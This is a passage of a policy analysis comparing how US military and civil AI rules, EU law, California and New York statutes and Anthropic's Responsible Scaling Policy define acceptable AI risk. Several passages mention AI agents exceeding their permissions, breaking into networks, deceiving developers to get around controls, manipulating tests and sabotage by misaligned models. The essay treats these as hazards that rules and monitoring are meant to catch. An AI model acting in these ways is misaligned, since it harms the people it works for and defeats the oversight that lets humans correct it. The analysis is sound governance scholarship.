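Measuring mission impact could catch some of these failures. A planning tool that sent fuel to the wrong base would presumably score badly. But an agent that finished its work quickly by opening files it had no permission to read might score well, because the misbehavior would help the mission. Other department rules, including the safety standard's requirement that programs track hazards, may still produce failure data, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to use it when deciding which projects get more money.

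### The case its authors make for speed

Hegseth argues that commercial AI models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a unit that waits a year for approval spends that year with a weaker model and its older faults. In his view, rapid deployment is how the department finds and fixes failures, because operators who use the AI give feedback "within days not years" and engineers can then send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

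In the June memorandum, President Trump also contends that competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, delay may harm both soldiers and civilians. Biden's 2024 memorandum shared part of this reasoning, warning that losing the technological lead would also erode safety and human rights abroad.

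This is a strong argument against comparing a new model with a perfect one, because the practical alternative is usually an older model or a tired analyst, and either may make more mistakes. The argument works best for tools such as translation software, where users often notice errors and can correct them before they cause much harm. It is weaker for target recommendations, because nobody can reverse a strike, and for failures that stay hidden, such as an agent exceeding its permissions unnoticed.

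Hegseth's claim that failure speeds up learning holds only if someone records the failures, which the strategy's metrics don't require. Engineers could test the claim that new models are more robust by running the old and new models on the same tasks, and switch only if the new one misbehaved no more often. For many tools, an automated comparison would fit easily within 30 days.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

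President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the 2024 framework. Its policy has four pillars. Adoption means removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source AI to government work. Assurance covers reliability and control, and accountability covers civil liberties and commanders' responsibility.

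Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines each quality:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions.
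- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

Of the terms NSPM-11 defines, steerability is the closest to alignment in the technical sense, so the memorandum gives agencies a better description of the alignment problem than the January strategy did. However, its definitions don't set a minimum standard that systems must meet.

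For an agent that orders helicopter parts, "without failure" literally means never placing a wrong order, which is more than anyone can expect of it or of a human clerk. Once the agency allows some wrong orders, it has to set the acceptable error rate itself, because the memorandum doesn't give one. "A level of performance" could mean 99% correct orders during a network outage, or 60%. If engineers instructed the agent to buy only from approved suppliers and it did so 97% of the time, they couldn't tell from the definition of steerability whether that was enough. A clerk who can cancel any bad order but checks only once a day will be too late if the parts ship within an hour.

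The phrase "designed to be" also matters, because a carefully designed system can still perform badly. A separate sentence requires testing to assure several qualities, including reliability and security, but not robustness, steerability or controllability. Agencies must, however, prioritize research on those three.

The White House also defines "AI incident response", which covers performance degradation and data loss, including from technical malfunctions. The public text never uses the term again, so it creates no duty to report or investigate incidents, though the memorandum's classified annex may. If an agent broke into an outside network while completing its assigned task, that might not count as degraded performance anyway.

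NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. This protects commanders, who can't rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw during a battle. But it also means that a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault needs approval before making any material change to fix it. The memorandum sets no deadline for that approval.

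The White House says commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", meaning the rules on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy in the same paragraph. That sentence doesn't cover the reliability and control of AI systems, though ordinary military responsibility still applies.

### Three kinds of exception

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may make exceptions, but only under stricter conditions than the ones Hegseth set for waiving test requirements.

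| | 2024 framework | January 2026 strategy | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an official can set aside | A minimum safety practice for one AI application or component | Any non-statutory requirement | The duty to end a vendor's contract |
| Who decides | The agency's chief AI officer | Barrier Removal Board | The head of the agency |
| Grounds | A written finding based on a risk assessment | Not given | The contract is necessary for national security |
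| Longest duration | One year, renewable | Not given | One year |
| Who must be told | Agency leaders and the national security adviser, plus a yearly public total | Not given | Two presidential advisers, within 30 days |

An agency that keeps a disfavored vendor must explain its decision to the White House within a month. Hegseth's strategy memorandum does not require a similar explanation from a board that waives a test. It also does not require the board to keep internal records, though the board may keep good ones.

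### Deadlines and missing documents

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. By September 3, 2026, officials were to update Directive 3000.09, issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, add the classified annex and plan an AI test range. By October 3, they were to revise purchasing rules so agencies could adopt new models quickly. A joint strategy for managing AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were due for White House review the same day.

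The memorandum does not require the testing methods to be ready before purchasing speeds up. If the purchasing rules were ready first, agencies could bring in models before they had a common way to test them.

The governance policy, the risk strategy and the testing methods, like the updated directive, had not appeared publicly by early December. Some of this work may be classified, so officials may still have met the deadlines. The governance policy matters most for the acceptable level of risk, since it could restore or omit the 2024 framework's instructions on when not to use a system. The White House wants the policy to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.

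### Disagreements over NSPM-11

The administration presents the memorandum as a correction. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The 2024 text doesn't support the vendor charge well. In it, Biden asked officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete and the government could draw on a wide range of AI systems.

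Commentators disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Former officials Nguyen and Horowitz see less of a break in their separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, published in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. The government depends on AI that it didn't build and can't easily replace, so it needs its own ways to check that AI. Nguyen calls the standard "precise" and expects it to produce systems that agencies test before deployment, monitor in use and can cut off when something goes wrong.

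That is a fair account of the aims, but the two requirements can still conflict. If a new model arrives on Monday and its tests will take until Friday, someone must decide whether troops get it before the tests are finished. For high-impact uses, the 2024 framework required an agency to test first or obtain a waiver. NSPM-11 calls for both speed and rigorous testing without specifying which takes priority. Nguyen also warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and put the assurance rules into law.

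Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 to reporters, finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. Both presidents wanted rapid adoption, and both made human commanders accountable for how the military uses AI. But on acceptable risk, NSPM-11 differs more from the memorandum it replaced than that phrase suggests. It contains no instruction to abandon a system whose risks exceed its benefits, and it does not provide for a public count of waivers.

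The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration revoked the framework's prohibited uses, high-impact categories and minimum practices without replacing them with a similar framework. That was accurate when EPIC published its criticism four days after the signing. But Trump had also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and kept general bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance, so the lasting effect depends on a policy the public has not seen.

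In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support much of the push for speed and call the removal of old barriers overdue, but they argue that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. In their view, NSPM-11 makes assurance a pillar but doesn't name an office to provide it or direct money to it.

Kane and Chaudhry are partly right about the responsible office. The White House names officials to write the risk strategy and the testing methods, including the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency, but it doesn't name anyone who must certify that a particular system is reliable enough to use. The planned test range and the research on reliability are both "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depend on funds that the memorandum doesn't provide. Kane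 and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to NSPM-11, but it comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

In their most useful argument, Kane and Chaudhry accept the goal of rapid adoption. They contend that people in the field learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then work around it. Skipping evaluation to meet a 30-day target could therefore reduce how much the military uses AI. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those rates are too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026, but wide variation between tasks would still be a reason to test a model on the job it will do.

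Horowitz mainly doubts the people who will apply the memorandum. He argues that a system of human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that the White House has spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no limits. He considers an update to Directive 3000.09 sensible in principle, but its value depends on the new text.

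## What civil governments write about acceptable AI risk

Civil governments mostly require someone to decide that an AI system's risk is acceptable, without setting the acceptable level themselves. In the United States, agency officials make that decision for the government's own systems. European Union law leaves it first to the company that develops or sells the system, and California lets developers choose the thresholds they use to manage catastrophic risks.

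### Rules for US civilian agencies

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. NSPM-11 cites it as a guide, where appropriate, for national security policy, although M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Federal agencies reported more than doubling their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

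The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, safety and critical infrastructure. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use doesn't fit the definition must explain why in writing.

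Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its impact
- monitor it in use
- train its operators
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and appeals, when appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment must include the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system. The person who accepts the risk must also sign the assessment.

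OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the program's results. Under the military's safety standard, by contrast, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A junior official may know the system better and decide faster, but one whose program depends on it has a reason to overlook its faults.

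Suppose a benefits agency buys AI to detect fraud, and tests show that it wrongly flags one honest claim in 200. If the agency receives 400,000 honest claims a year, the AI will flag 2,000 of them. Even if the reviewer objects, an official can sign off, and the agency can use the AI if it follows the other practices and considers its safeguards adequate. If the agency had skipped the tests without a waiver, it would have to stop using the AI, even if the AI wrongly flagged only one honest claim in a million.

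That duty to stop has applied in full since April 2026, when the agencies' one-year period for documenting the minimum practices ended. OMB also requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing at "an appropriate level", and to stop using it if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". But OMB gives no figure for either condition, so the benefits agency would have to decide for itself whether 2,000 wrongly flagged claims were too many.

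An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law and government policy allow.

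Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. OMB doesn't define "limited", so a six-month trial across a whole state might qualify.

### Removing barriers and trying tools early

OMB also instructs agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that inhibit innovation and responsible adoption. The largest agencies had 180 days to develop public strategies for doing so. Unlike Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, the memorandum doesn't list testing among the barriers. Officials still need a waiver or a certified pilot to skip a required test of a high-impact system, so the instruction mainly affects checks that agencies have added themselves.

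The chief AI officers have conflicting roles, however. They decide whether an AI project can skip a safeguard, but a fact sheet on the memorandum also describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

M-25-21 replaced OMB's March 2024 memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* presents the change as largely a continuation, and the grounds for a waiver are nearly identical. But OMB replaced several risk categories with one, as ML Strategies (2025) noted. In 2024, it had distinguished AI that affected people's safety from AI that affected their rights.

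M-24-10 told agencies not to use a high-stakes system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to describe the expected benefits and potential impacts, but it omits that instruction. The White House dropped a similar instruction for national security systems when it issued NSPM-11.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House extended the push for speed to private industry. It said the bottleneck was slow adoption, particularly in large organizations, and called for a "try-first" culture. Its proposals included regulatory sandboxes, where companies could rapidly deploy and test AI tools while sharing their data and results.

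Trying tools early makes sense when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. For example, a law firm can compare an AI's contract summaries with its lawyers' own before relying on them. The White House plan doesn't specify what results should end a trial, but the White House acknowledged in the chapter on research that AI's unpredictability makes it difficult to use where lives are at stake.

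### Why NIST sets no tolerance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, sets no risk tolerance. NIST reasons that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use, varies with laws and social norms, and will change as AI and those norms change. It adds that organizations have different priorities and resources. A 2% error rate might be fine for film recommendations but disastrous for drug doses, so a single figure for all AI would be useless.

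In its framework, NIST asks each organization to document its own risk tolerance and show that a system's residual risk doesn't exceed it. NIST also suggests profiles for particular uses, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way to produce guidance for sectors such as finance and healthcare. It comes closest to setting its own limit when it advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

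This approach works only as well as the limit each organization chooses. Two hospitals could set error limits of one in 100 and one in 10,000 for the same diagnostic tool, and both would be following the framework.

A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that organizations set minimum performance thresholds for deciding whether to deploy, but it gives no figures. In the Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework, but these changes would not add a risk tolerance.

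### Who judges risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes acceptable risk a legal requirement for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Article 9 requires the provider, generally the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

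The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but in practice the provider does so first. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, may need approval from an independent assessor. National authorities can later order changes to a system or take it off the market if they find that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it meets the Act's other requirements.

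Article 9 also restricts how providers reach their judgment. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and unlike the ALARP rule, this standard makes no allowance for cost. They must also test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand.

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might decide before testing that the software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified people. If the test shows 3%, the company can't claim afterward that its limit was 3%. This rule is the closest any of these civil texts comes to requiring a numerical acceptance criterion. But the company chooses its own limit, and a competitor might choose 10%. An authority that objected would have to argue that 10% was inappropriate for hiring software.

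The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in late July that the amendments were in force.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. That is reasonable, because the Act has no technical criteria for "acceptable" risk. But job applicants must wait another 16 months for the protection the requirements provide.

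### Risk tiers and a safety margin

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the models' capabilities could cause. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

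For each of these, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may also consider how the model tends to behave (its "propensities"), which matters because capability alone is a poor guide to misbehavior. The company must then justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose it decides that a model would be too dangerous if it could complete half of a set of hacking tasks unaided. If the testers think they may have underestimated the model by ten percentage points, and expect new tools to add another five, the company should treat a score of 35% as the limit.

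If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must fix the problem before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. But the code doesn't set the tiers or the size of the margin, so a company could combine a large margin with a very permissive limit.

Again, the company judges the risk first, but it must send its reasoning to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. ComplexDiscovery reported that the postponement did not delay the office's full enforcement role, which was still due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine providers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

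### California's definition of a catastrophe

*California SB 53*, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

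- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An incident that seriously injured 51 people would therefore meet the threshold, but ten separate incidents that killed 40 people each would not, unless one of them also caused enough property damage.

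The law has no similar threshold for probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers, but it doesn't distinguish a chance of one in 100 from one in 10,000. The definition identifies which risks developers must manage, but the law sets no level of risk above which they can't deploy a model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy.

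The total risk depends heavily on the missing probability. If six developers each had a one-in-100 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and those chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 45%. If each developer's chance were one in 10,000, it would be about 0.6%. All six could comply with SB 53 in either case, as long as they published frameworks and followed them.

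Legislators had a practical reason to leave out a numerical risk limit. A state official could hardly check a developer's claim to have met a limit of one in 10,000, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The law's stated aim is to increase transparency.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's published promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise less, because a precise limit is easier to break than a vague one.

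SB 53 also requires developers to report some misbehavior before it causes a catastrophe. They must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. They must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into another company's network but hurt nobody and didn't deceive the developer.

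New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same severity threshold and also sets no acceptable probability, but it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version, replaced in March 2026, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to a summary in National Law Review.

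### The five questions and the force of law

| Text | Which event? | How often, and per what unit? | Who decides? | What follows? | Does it bind by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Harm from high-impact AI | Not given | The official who signs; the chief AI officer for waivers | The agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices | It binds federal agencies |
| AI Action Plan | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | No |
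| NIST framework | Chosen by the organization | Chosen by the organization | The organization | Advice to stop if risk is unacceptable | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Thresholds chosen by the provider | The provider, then authorities | Authorities can order changes or withdrawal | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm from powerful models | Capability tiers chosen by the company | The company, under AI Office supervision | The company must fix the problem before continuing | No, but the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk does |
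| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Not given | The developer | Penalties for breaking its own framework | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Not given | The developer | Penalties for breaking its own framework | Yes, from January 2027 |

M-25-21 binds agencies but gives the public no rights. A claimant whom the benefits agency wrongly flagged could use the agency's appeals process, but couldn't sue simply because the agency had broken OMB's rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

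Some legislators want governments to have a larger role in judging AI risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

That standard is close to the one New York had just removed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defends the original, arguing that it would have provided recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Hochul's objection has some merit, because a developer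 can't test a model against the word "unreasonable". The May bill would partly address this by requiring regulators to write detailed standards and review them every year.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

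## What AI companies write about acceptable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

No government set the level of acceptable risk. Companies could define a threshold by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or where people would use it. Most chose abilities, and very few have published a figure for the risk they accept. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, counts 12 companies with frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

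### From ability to release decision

A direct limit on risk might allow a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows how to test a model against that figure, but testers can check before release whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Capability thresholds rely on that kind of test, on the assumption that a model below the threshold can't add much to the danger.

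Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't fix the tests in advance. Its evaluators might, for example, compare how far students get on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model.

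If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous content and controls on which trusted users may bypass them. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights against theft because a thief would need them to run a copy.

Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough for release.

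If 2,000 people a year sought this kind of help and the safeguards stopped 99.5% of them, ten would still get it. Whether that is too many depends on how many of the ten could go on to build a weapon and how many would have managed to without AI, and the policy sets no figure for either.

A model's abilities are a reasonable starting point for judging the risk of misuse, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't teach anyone to grow them. Abilities are a poorer guide to misbehavior, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems "in high-stakes settings". A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

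For that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to publish reports describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommended standard too, but again gives no guarantee, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its firm commitment on misbehavior is to disclose the risk, and it sets no maximum. The policy does not cover failures well below the threshold, such as an agent deleting a customer's files every week.

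### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of model ability with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of required protections. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

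The commitment to pause always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cases where any competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was a binding promise. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

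The 2024 version also replaced a numerical safety margin with informal estimates. The original policy had called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic had tested and a dangerous level of ability, but Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well. Both reasons are credible, but an outsider can check whether a company kept a sixfold buffer far more easily than whether its informal estimates were careful.

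Another Anthropic threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

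Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic did not avoid the analysis entirely, since it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Williams and Freund identify several other things it removed:

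- the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable
- the ladder of safety levels for more advanced models
- the commitment to protect future models against theft by the most capable governments, which became a recommendation to the whole industry
- radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. The rewrite mainly weakened its promises about future models.

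### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since total risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

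Another reason is that the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Any threshold that a company judges for itself has this weakness. But the weakness is also an argument for letting someone else judge, which would remove the motive while keeping the consequences of crossing the threshold. Anthropic partly agrees, since it says that ideally third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

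The last reason is feasibility. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the highest level of security on a scale developed by RAND, a US research organization, isn't currently possible. A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level would therefore be a promise to stop indefinitely, and few people expected the company to do that.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They see three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report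 finding unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction if Anthropic published it alongside a decision to deploy anyway.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had covered AI that could significantly help a team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording tightens the threshold by covering damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but loosens it by requiring that the AI be able to replace scarce world-class specialists.

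The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In version 3.4, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

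Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI only keeps progress steady. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI prevented the drop, the threshold would not be met, even though AI doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

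In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

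On November 9, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first statement is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Using forecasts lets Anthropic act before it has the evidence, but outsiders can't check the forecasts, which remain mostly private.

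Crossing this threshold commits the company to a work plan:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by people and models
- systematic tests of how Claude tends to behave
- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
- public risk reports with outside review.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal for the internal search for weaknesses, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with the bounty programs it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but it had published the goal, the deadline and the method of assessment in advance. None of the five items requires the company to hold a model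 back.

### Risk reports and who signs them

Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports make Anthropic unusually open about its reasoning. But the policy sets no criterion for acceptable risk, so the company decides anew each time how much risk the benefits can justify.

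Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misalignment through a chain of claims, much like a safety case. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". It then argues that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

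The structure lets critics challenge one claim at a time, but they have to guess what probability a phrase such as "very unlikely" means.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if a major part of Anthropic's justification for going ahead was that other companies' systems pose risks anyway, which is called a marginal-risk argument. The US military's safety standard bases who must sign on the level of risk, but Anthropic bases it on the kind of argument, so the two executives alone could accept a high risk on the grounds that its benefits were large.

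When a report relies on marginal risk, Anthropic must also compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. This rule is valuable because a comparison with competitors alone could hide how large the risks are.

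Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must not have a financial interest in the company.

### What Anthropic promises if its competitors behave

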